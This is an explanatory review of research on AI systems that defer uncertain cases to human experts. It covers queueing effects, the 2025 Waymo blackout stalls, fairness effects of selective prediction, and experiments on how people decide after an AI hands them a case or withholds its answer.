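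This policy requires knowing how reliable the model is. The researchers had small Qwen language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. This share was informative on two collections of mathematics questions, where treating it as the probability of being right generally worked about as well as learning the true accuracy. It was almost useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, treating the share as a probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

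But the system also needs these busy experts in order to learn, because it gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the question and an expert reviews it. Suppose the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right. If the system relies on this record, it will stop deferring such answers and never get the evidence that the early run was lucky. The paper instead proposes using a cautious estimate of accuracy, near the bottom of the range that the evidence allows. Answers with little evidence behind them are then rated less reliable and go to an expert more often, unless the queue is too long for the check to be worthwhile. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't cover photographs that the specialist can't read either.

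*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar problem on social platforms, where an algorithm decides whether to remove a post and whether to send it to a human reviewer. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds for both decisions. Standard learning to defer would assume a fixed cost per review and an immediate answer, but in a congested system the reviews the algorithm learns from arrive late. Separating the two decisions matters because a post stays either visible or hidden while it waits for review, and the wrong choice does harm until a reviewer reaches it.

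### When many cases arrive at once

The waiting-time formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but cases from a failure region often don't. If a clinic's lamp breaks, for example, every photograph that day is dark. Suppose 30 cases arrive in one hour instead of the usual 8, and the experts can clear 10 an hour. That leaves 20 cases waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by only two cases an hour, so the experts need about ten hours to catch up.

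Something similar happened to the driverless taxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for the reply. The remote worker advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

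Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed, so some cars stood at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

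The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to have counted each stop as a separate car.

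Most of the time, the cars did not need an expert with better judgment. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet. KQED reported that by March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. A ratio that is sufficient when requests are spread out can leave far too few operators when a single cause makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

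Much of the disruption affected people who were not Waymo's customers. The SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. So the hotline that dispatchers used to deal with the effects of the first queue was overloaded too.

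Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, so freeing one car could require moving another first. Answering requests in the order they arrive could therefore leave a car stuck even after it gets a reply.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The published facts support him. Stopping to ask for help is cautious when one car does it at one intersection, but not when hundreds do it and nobody is free to answer.

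Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out. In a region-wide power cut, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The logic is the same as deferring less when the queue is long, and cars cross some intersections without the second check they would once have had. The company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents but gave the city no numbers.

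From July 2026, California law requires operators of driverless cars to run a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. That month, after more gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

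### Unequal effects on groups

Withholding uncertain answers usually makes the remaining ones more accurate on average, but some groups of people may gain little or even lose. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. When the system withheld half of its answers in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the group where the model did worst and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

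When a system identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy in the worst group fell as it withheld more answers. This happens when a model is more confident in its wrong answers for a group than in its right ones. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 cases right and withholds the 50 answers it is least confident in, 35 of which were right. It is then right on 25 of the remaining 50, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

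One of the datasets shows how this could harm patients. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. If the model labels these patients healthy with high confidence, a confidence threshold won't send them to a doctor.

Jones and colleagues found that withholding predictions improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires a group label for each training case, which organisations often lack or may not collect.

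Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three models that classify photographs by comparing them with written descriptions. One test used birds on land or water backgrounds. With a confidence threshold set to answer 80% of photographs, the share answered in the group with the lowest coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. The threshold used the margin, the difference between the model's scores for its two best labels. The margin is larger when the background matches the bird, so waterbirds over land and landbirds over water tend to get fewer answers.

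Using only the score of the best label reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among answered photographs by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The solution did not carry over to a second collection, of everyday objects in six settings, where it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the models, mixing random noise into the margin did at least as well on both coverage and errors. Sahoo and colleagues suggest this comparison as a routine check, because noise makes coverage more equal by making the choice of cases more arbitrary.

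Whether patients are worse off when a model answers fewer of their cases depends on what happens to the cases it hands on. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends sending patients to specialist review as soon as someone discovers that a model does badly on their group, even if nobody can explain why. These patients benefit if the specialist is more accurate than the model and sees them quickly. If the specialist has a long queue, they get better decisions but wait longer.

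In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues examine this under British law, using loan applications as one example. Lenders often have less data on under-represented groups, so a model tends to be less certain about them. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, these applicants face slower decisions that depend more on which loan officer they get, while similar applicants from other groups get the AI-assisted process. The researchers argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could also do this deliberately, using uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it would rather not serve.

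The case for human review is weaker for loans than for eye photographs. An ophthalmologist can examine the patient, but a loan officer cannot predict better than the model whether someone will repay in three years. Sargeant and colleagues therefore prefer to show the officer every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. They think this is easier to defend legally because every decision draws on the same kind of information, but they say it is uncertain whether it would improve decisions.

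## How people decide after an AI hands them a case

Researchers usually estimate how well a deferral system works with people by reusing answers that people gave earlier without AI, so nobody uses the system during the test. The system chooses which cases to hand over, and the researchers count the old human answers for those. In the 1,000-case example, the AI gets 760 of the 800 ordinary cases right. The frontline user is right on 55% of cases in the failure region, so handing her the other 200 adds 110 right answers, and the team's accuracy is 87%.

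This calculation assumes she decides exactly as she would without the AI. But a message that the AI has left a photograph to her may make her look harder, or may make her think there is nothing to find. It may also change how she uses the AI's answers on the other cases. A router trained on her old answers has the same assumption built in.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on wildlife photographs. Automatic cameras in the Serengeti take a picture whenever something seems to move, and about seven in ten pictures show no animal. The researchers' AI scores each picture for how likely it is to contain an animal and hands those with scores in a middle band to people. The researchers set the band so that people would check about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000.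 The AI was right on 97.8% of the test pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it handed over.

They then showed 80 of the handed-over pictures to 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), and 20 with both. The AI's predictions were right for exactly half of the pictures. Nobody told the participants that the AI had deferred on all 80 pictures.

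| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "Deferred" only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.6% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers published.)

One short message raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no message. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but did not record how long people spent. The message also helped both of the specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures and took the same test.

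A gain of that size matters more when the AI hands over a larger share of its cases. The Serengeti system hands over only 1% of pictures, so a 3.5-point gain on those adds less than 0.04 points to its overall accuracy. In the 1,000-case example, the same gain on 200 cases would prevent seven errors and save 700, about a third of what escalating those cases to the specialist saves, and the message costs almost nothing.

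Seeing the AI's prediction did more harm than good. Compared with no message, it raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong. Accuracy on the second group fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reason is that people also did worse on the pictures the AI got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. So right predictions could correct only about a third of their answers, while wrong predictions could spoil about half. By these figures, seeing a right prediction corrected about 15% of the wrong answers, and seeing a wrong prediction spoiled about 17% of the right ones, so people could hardly tell good advice from bad.

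They also followed the AI more when they were unsure of their own answer. The AI's answer was based on the same blurred shape in the grass, so they were double counting shared clues, as Amin and colleagues describe. Following the AI more would have made sense if it had other evidence.

Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often it is right. If a right prediction adds g points to people's accuracy and a wrong one takes away h, showing it helps only when the share of right predictions among the handed-over cases is above

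h / (g + h)

With Bondi and colleagues' figures, showing the AI's predictions helps only if the AI is right on more than 8.7 / 13.8, or 63%, of the cases it hands over. Their AI was right on 57.7% of those cases, so showing its predictions on an ordinary batch would lower people's accuracy by less than one point, compared with 1.8 points in the experiment, where the AI was right on half the cases. The AI in the 1,000-case example is right on 55% of the failure region. If the frontline user reacted like these participants, she would do slightly better without seeing its answer.

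### When a missing answer looks like a "no"

A system that gives several answers about one case can withhold some of them and show the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, using the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition is often caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these, and doctors treat each one differently. An AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each cause.

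Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw every score. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before starting, this second group had to pass a check that they understood the message to mean that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

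The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which of the 135 scores to withhold. They withheld 28, and only about one in ten of those 28 was right. No working system could choose so well, because it would not already know the diagnoses. The table covers decisions about the 28 conditions whose scores were withheld.

| | No AI | AI's mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
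| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition whom they treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the incorrect scores undid the rise in needless treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the 11-point rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

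The results for the clinicians' diagnoses were milder. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, recovered to 62%, close to the baseline of 63%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not significant, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. The clinicians seem to have become more likely to answer "no" in general when a score was missing. They also treated their three patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference from the baseline, but it can't explain differences between the two groups that used the AI.

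Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Even after passing the check, clinicians may take a missing score to mean that the AI found nothing. Or the scores they can see may draw their attention, so that if the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, they think of pneumonia first. The wildlife experiment had only one question, so no other answer could draw attention away from it.

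Experience with such tools may help. When scores were withheld, missed treatments were 13 points above the baseline among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and 2 points above it among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference because the subgroups were too small.

How bad this is depends on what the hospital does now. A hospital that already shows its clinicians every score would reduce needless treatment by withholding the incorrect ones, and would miss about as many treatments as before. A hospital that has no AI and adopted this system would miss more treatments for these conditions, which may harm patients more than needless treatment does. But on the other 107 scores, which were mostly right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group with some scores withheld.

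Weighting the two sets of scores by size gives a rough total of 73% for clinicians alone, 74% for the AI alone, 75% for clinicians who saw all the scores and 77% for clinicians with the wrong scores withheld. This last result would be complementarity, but it depends on withholding exactly the 28 wrong scores. A real system would let some wrong scores through and withhold some correct ones, and clinicians would then lose useful advice and perhaps lean towards "no".

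### What withholding does to trust in later answers

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that users think less of a system that sometimes gives no answer, a worry that may make designers hesitate to build one. In the study, 108 people decided whether short phrases from shoppers described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions they were told came from a retailer's software. The suggestions for clear phrases were always right. For ten ambiguous phrases, such as one about quality mattering more than brand, one group got right suggestions, one got wrong suggestions and one got none.

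People rated all three versions of the software about equally for performance, competence and trustworthiness. For performance, the version that was always right scored 6.00 out of 7, the version that withheld suggestions scored 5.89, and the version with wrong suggestions scored 5.75. People's ratings were therefore not a good guide to how well the software helped them. Each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust.

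Their accuracy on the ambiguous phrases differed far more, at 76% with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. About half of those who saw suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. By the formula above, a suggestion would have to be right at least 79% of the time (27 / 34) to be worth showing. That figure is rough because the 7-point gain from right suggestions was not statistically significant.

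Ratings of a system are weak evidence about whether people will follow it later. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured what people did. The 455 participants in their analysis answered eight questions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they had been right.

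One group got AI advice on every question. In the other group, the AI withheld advice on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and participants saw "No advice available." The researchers had told this second group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be useful. On the last two questions, both groups got sound advice to switch to a different option.

| Share who took the advice on the last two questions | AI always advised | AI had withheld advice twice |
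|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. The group that rated itself highly was much smaller, so the two changes nearly cancel out across the whole sample. A company that tested such a feature without separating the groups could easily conclude that it had no effect.

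The AI withheld advice at random, so better advice can't explain the result. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, withholding seems to have prevented a decline in how often they took the AI's advice. Before the AI first withheld anything, about 60% of them took its advice in both groups. Afterwards, 67% did in the group with withheld advice and 41% in the other. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted, so their reactions depended on how good they believed they were.

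Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to weigh up advice, and get a rest when the AI occasionally withholds it. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI had withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 points of a 15-point difference, so most of the effect is unexplained.

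The comparison group may partly explain this. When one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to switch to a different good option, even if their first choice was equally good. Such advice could well irritate someone who knows the subject. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who met more disagreement took less advice later, but the experiment had no group that simply received fewer pointless suggestions.

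These results are relevant to the 800 cases that the AI keeps in the 1,000-case example. If the frontline user still sees and approves the AI's answers in those cases, the AI's behavior in the failure region may change how often she accepts them. A simulation built from old records doesn't account for this effect.

### Measuring people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence

The experiments so far each compare a few fixed messages. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, instead measured how accurate people are at every level of confidence the AI might state. They define V(x) as the probability that a person judges a yes/no case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should therefore hand the case to a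 person when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

This is the deferral rule, except that the person's accuracy is now measured in people who were shown the AI's figure. The measurement therefore already includes any tendency to follow the figure too much, ignore it or make less effort.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 people online judge 30 statements each from a database built on Wikipedia. The screen showed OpenAI's GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. Only the participants could search the web. They earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the right answer after each statement.

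| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right if it decides | Person right after seeing the figure, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The two curves cross at 33% and 69%, so the best policy is to give people the statements in between and let the AI decide the rest. People did worse than a figure they could have copied, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to overconfidence. When participants marked a statement as certainly false, it was true 29% of the time.

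The shape of V also determines whether to show people the AI's probability on the cases they receive. Suppose half of the handed-over statements have a probability of 40% and half have 60%. If people see the figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they know only that half of the statements are true, it is V(0.5). When V is convex (bends upwards), the average is at least as high as V(0.5), so showing the figures can't lower accuracy. The estimated curve was close to convex, but it was nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so showing the figures could improve accuracy only slightly.

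A second experiment, with 2,000 other people, tested these forecasts.

| Policy | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see its probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without it | 67.3% | 68.9% |

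GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of cases. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by 1.4 points over that, and showing people the AI's probability for their share added another 0.2 points, which could be chance. When people decided every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by 3.4 points, because they then also saw it for the cases on which the AI was confident and usually right.

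The unchanged-behaviour assumption was fairly accurate here. People without AI help were right on 64% of the statements in the uncertain middle band. The V curve also gives 64% for people told only that 57% of the statements in the band were true, and the policy built on the curve performed as forecast. Old records would have predicted people's accuracy on the handed-over statements about as well as the new method.

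Records of unaided decisions would predict people's accuracy less well if being handed a case changed what people expected. If the AI decides only the statements it thinks are probably true and passes on the rest, people who know this should be more willing to call a statement false. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people would be right on 65.3% of the statements passed on to them, while predictions from the unaided records give 61.2%. The researchers did not test this policy, so the 4-point gap is between two forecasts.

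Their method assumes that people respond only to the probability, not to how the system words it or why the case reached them. The experiments did not test this assumption, because every message was a plain probability. In the wildlife experiment, simply knowing that the AI had deferred changed people's accuracy, which suggests that wording can matter.

In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of using a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from that year, was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. With Sol, the best policy would hand 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by 0.4 points instead of 2.3. This estimate reuses the V curve from 2024, when people could search the web and the AI could not. Because Sol can read the same pages as people, it probably shares more of their evidence, so they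 may add even less than the estimate implies.

### Whether to show the AI's answer at handover

Bondi and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on handed-over cases. In the hospital experiment, clinicians were right 50% of the time when they saw the AI's mostly wrong scores and 55% of the time when those scores were withheld. Agarwal and colleagues found no harm from showing the prediction and perhaps a tiny benefit. The tasks differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The finance experiment didn't test this effect, because its participants never saw the advice that the AI withheld.

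| | Wildlife pictures | Respiratory failure | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | A yes/no prediction | A score from 0 to 100 for each cause | A calibrated probability |
| How often it was right on handed-over cases | 50% | About 10% | 50% to 69%, as stated |
| What the person had that the AI lacked | Nothing beyond the picture | Medical history and examination findings | Web search |

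The form of the answer is probably the most important difference. People who see a probability of 55% can tell that the AI is very unsure, so they have little reason to change their minds, but "No animal present" doesn't show them that uncertainty. In the wildlife experiment, people scored about 59% when they saw both the prediction and a message that the AI had deferred, and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral message, so the message did not fully offset the prediction's effect.

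Participants had also learned different things about the AI. In the wildlife experiment, the AI was right on nine of the ten practice pictures but only half of the pictures that counted. Someone who had learned to trust it during practice would naturally rely on it too much afterwards. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers explained that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, tested whether participants understood this, and showed them how the AI had done after each statement.

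The third difference is what evidence people have. People who can search the web can find out that the AI is wrong, and in the fact-checking experiment their judgements were only weakly related to the AI's once the researchers controlled for whether the statement was true. People who have only the same picture as the AI tend to get the same cases wrong.

No experiment changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Additional evidence doesn't always protect people, since the clinicians had an examination and a medical history to go on and the wrong scores still misled them.

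The fact-checking result understates the case for hiding the answer in a failure region, because it depends on calibrated probabilities. The hypothetical classifier from earlier outputs 80% confidence on dark photographs but is right on only 40% of them. Showing a nurse that 80% would be worse than showing her nothing. The developers could recalibrate the figure on dark photographs alone and show her 40%, or hide the grade and tell her that the classifier has deferred.

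If they hide it, the wording needs care. When the system answers several questions about one patient, the hospital experiment suggests that "the model defers to you" may not be enough to stop people from reading a missing answer as a "no". The message could instead give the reason, for example that the photograph is too dark to grade, and add that disease is no less likely than usual. None of these experiments tested such a message. Participants also could not pass difficult cases to anyone else, so the experiments measured the accuracy of people who had to answer.

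A clinic can test fairly easily whether seeing the classifier's grade changes its own nurses' accuracy. It can show the grade on a random half of the photographs the classifier hands over, hide it on the rest, and have a specialist grade all of them later. With 200 photographs in each half, the clinic could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in accuracy. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the wildlife experiment would take several thousand.

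## When the frontline user has to decide to escalate

In the experiments on deferral, the system selected which cases to hand over. Many workplaces have no such system, so a case reaches a specialist only if the frontline user sends it. Teaching her the AI's failure regions shows her where the AI is weak, but to pick the right cases she also has to know where she is weak herself and whether the specialist would do better.

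Suppose the user has examined 40 of the 200 patients in the failure region of the 1,000-case example. She errs on 25% of those and on 50% of the other 160, which averages to the original 45%. Accepting the AI's answers on all 200 costs 9,000, and escalating all of them costs 7,000. If she knows that she is more accurate on the 40, she decides those herself and escalates the rest, at a cost of 40 × 25 + 160 × 35 = 6,600. But if she is confident about a random half of the 200 and decides those herself, the cost is 100 × 45 + 100 × 35 = 8,000. Her overconfidence loses 1,000 of the 2,000 that escalating all 200 would save, which is more than the 400 she would gain from knowing where she is more accurate.

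She can also be wrong about the specialist, who may be no better able to read a photograph clouded by a cataract.

Research on teaching people about AI errors mostly leaves out these other two kinds of knowledge. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) uses "defer" in the opposite sense, to mean that a person follows the machine. In its model, the learner decides whether to rely on the AI's prediction using a general belief about the AI and a rule for cases that resemble the teaching examples. In the later experiment on describing an AI's behaviour, participants also chose between accepting and overriding the AI.

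No published experiment seems to have both taught people an AI's failure regions and let them pass cases to somebody better. Such an experiment would need four groups. One would get a description of the failure regions, one would be able to pass cases to a specialist, one would have both, and one would have neither. In the 1,000-case example, the description and the specialist save nothing unless people have both, so an experiment that adds only one could miss the benefit.

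### Judging one's own ability

The best evidence on self-knowledge comes from experiments in which people could hand cases to an AI. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), 449 people recruited online labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Some participants could delegate any photograph to an image classifier from the mid-2010s. They knew its overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

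| Who labelled the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Someone who always knew whether the person or the AI was right | 89.9% |

People scored 2.4 points higher when they could delegate, but the difference could be chance. Someone who delegated every photograph without looking would have scored 77%.

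To see what went wrong, the researchers compared how often people delegated each photograph with how many unaided people labeled it correctly. Among the easier photographs, people sensibly delegated more often as difficulty increased. The fitted line rises from about 2% delegation when everyone could label the photograph to 18% when 70% could. Below 70% the line is flat, so people delegated a photograph that hardly anyone could label about as often as one that most people could.

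The 87.0% figure needs some caution because the AI never delegated anything. The 146 people in that group labelled all 100 photographs without knowing an AI was involved. Afterwards, the researchers counted the people's answers wherever the AI's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of unaided people, and the AI's answers everywhere else. Knowing about the deferral might have changed people's answers, but that effect was small in the wildlife experiment, so the 10-point gain over the AI alone would probably remain. Only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

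A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants simply lacked a good rule. Everyone rated their certainty on each photograph from 1 to 4, and the rule was to delegate any photograph they rated below 4.

| Group | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule made people delegate far more, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was barely significant. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

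People delegated the photographs they felt unsure about, but how sure they felt was a poor guide on the hard ones. This was a bigger problem than reluctance to use the AI. In the group with no rule, the answers people kept were right 87% of the time at the highest level of certainty and 43% at the lowest. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label, average certainty was unrelated to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to assess what they can and can't do.

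They also suspect that some people in the third group claimed to be certain so that they could keep their photographs. An organisation that escalates cases whenever staff report low confidence might have the same problem.

In a third experiment, people saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph, but they still delegated no better. This is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't work, because half the people in each group delegated no more than about one photograph in 100. Accuracy was also about 20 points lower than in the earlier experiments, which the researchers link to poorer work on the recruitment platform during the pandemic.

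A nurse deciding whether to message the ophthalmologist also has to judge whether she can handle the case herself. Her decision is harder in one respect, because each case she escalates takes up a specialist's time, whereas participants gave up nothing by delegating a photograph to the AI. She therefore has to rank her difficult cases, and these participants could not tell one difficult case from another.

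Other studies also suggest that people decide based on how sure they feel. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), confident people delegated less to an AI, even after the analysis controlled for how accurate they thought the AI was. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), 19 people who searched videos for stalled blood vessels said they turned to the AI when they were unsure. Working with an AI may make that feeling less reliable. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4.

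### Telling people more before they choose

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested something close to a description of failure regions. They asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. For each of 12 cases, people could answer or delegate to an AI that was more accurate than they were. One group could look up the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, another could look up how common high incomes were among each kind, a third could see both, and a fourth could see neither.

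Showing people only the AI's accuracy figures raised joint accuracy by 2.5 points, and showing them only the income figures raised it by 1.7, but these gains could be due to chance. Showing them both raised it by 7.2 points over showing them neither, which was a significant gain. People who saw both did not delegate significantly more cases than people who saw neither, so Spitzer and colleagues conclude that they chose better cases to delegate.

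This fits the idea that knowing the AI's weak spots is not enough unless people can also judge how hard a case is for them. But people can also infer a lot about the answers from the income figures, so part of the gain may come from better answers on the cases they kept.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* measures self-knowledge more directly and in professionals. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats and could delegate any of the predictions to an AI. Half of the agents first saw charts of how the AI weighed each feature of a flat, such as its size or age. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real price.

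| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of flats delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, agent and AI together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation made agents less confident without making them significantly better at pricing. They then delegated more flats and priced the rest more accurately, apparently because they had delegated the ones they would have misjudged most. Even so, the AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so agents in both groups would have done better to delegate every flat.

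In a second experiment, finance and insurance workers predicted which borrowers had repaid their loans. The experiment measured their confidence on each loan, which matters more for escalation than a general sense of one's own ability. Without an explanation, average confidence was 69.8% on loans that people usually judged correctly and 67.5% on the others. The explanation widened that gap from 2.3 points to 5.2. Accuracy on the two groups of loans differed by 34 points (80.5% against 46.2%), so people still had very little idea which loans they judged badly.

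Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI reasoned differently from them. This suggests that any training on failure regions should also show people their own error rates on the same groups of cases, which would be easy to add. A nurse who learns that she misgrades 45% of dark photographs does not have to judge her accuracy on them by how sure she feels.

### Asking another person

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) comes closest to an experiment on escalation by people who have AI advice. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, some of the 428 participants also saw another online worker's answer to every review.

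These second opinions made people more sceptical of the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, people followed its wrong answers 12.0 points less often but rejected its right answers 6.1 points more often. The AI was right three times in four, so the two effects roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not change significantly. In a second experiment, it made little difference whether participants thought the opinion came from a person or another AI.

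By these figures, getting a second opinion on every case raises accuracy overall only if the AI is right less than 66% of the time (12.0 / (12.0 + 6.1)). The AI in the 1,000-case example is right on 55% of cases in the failure region and 95% of cases outside it. If its users reacted like these participants, second opinions would raise their accuracy by about 2 points inside the region and lower it by about 5 points outside. With a description of the region, users could ask for second opinions only on cases inside it.

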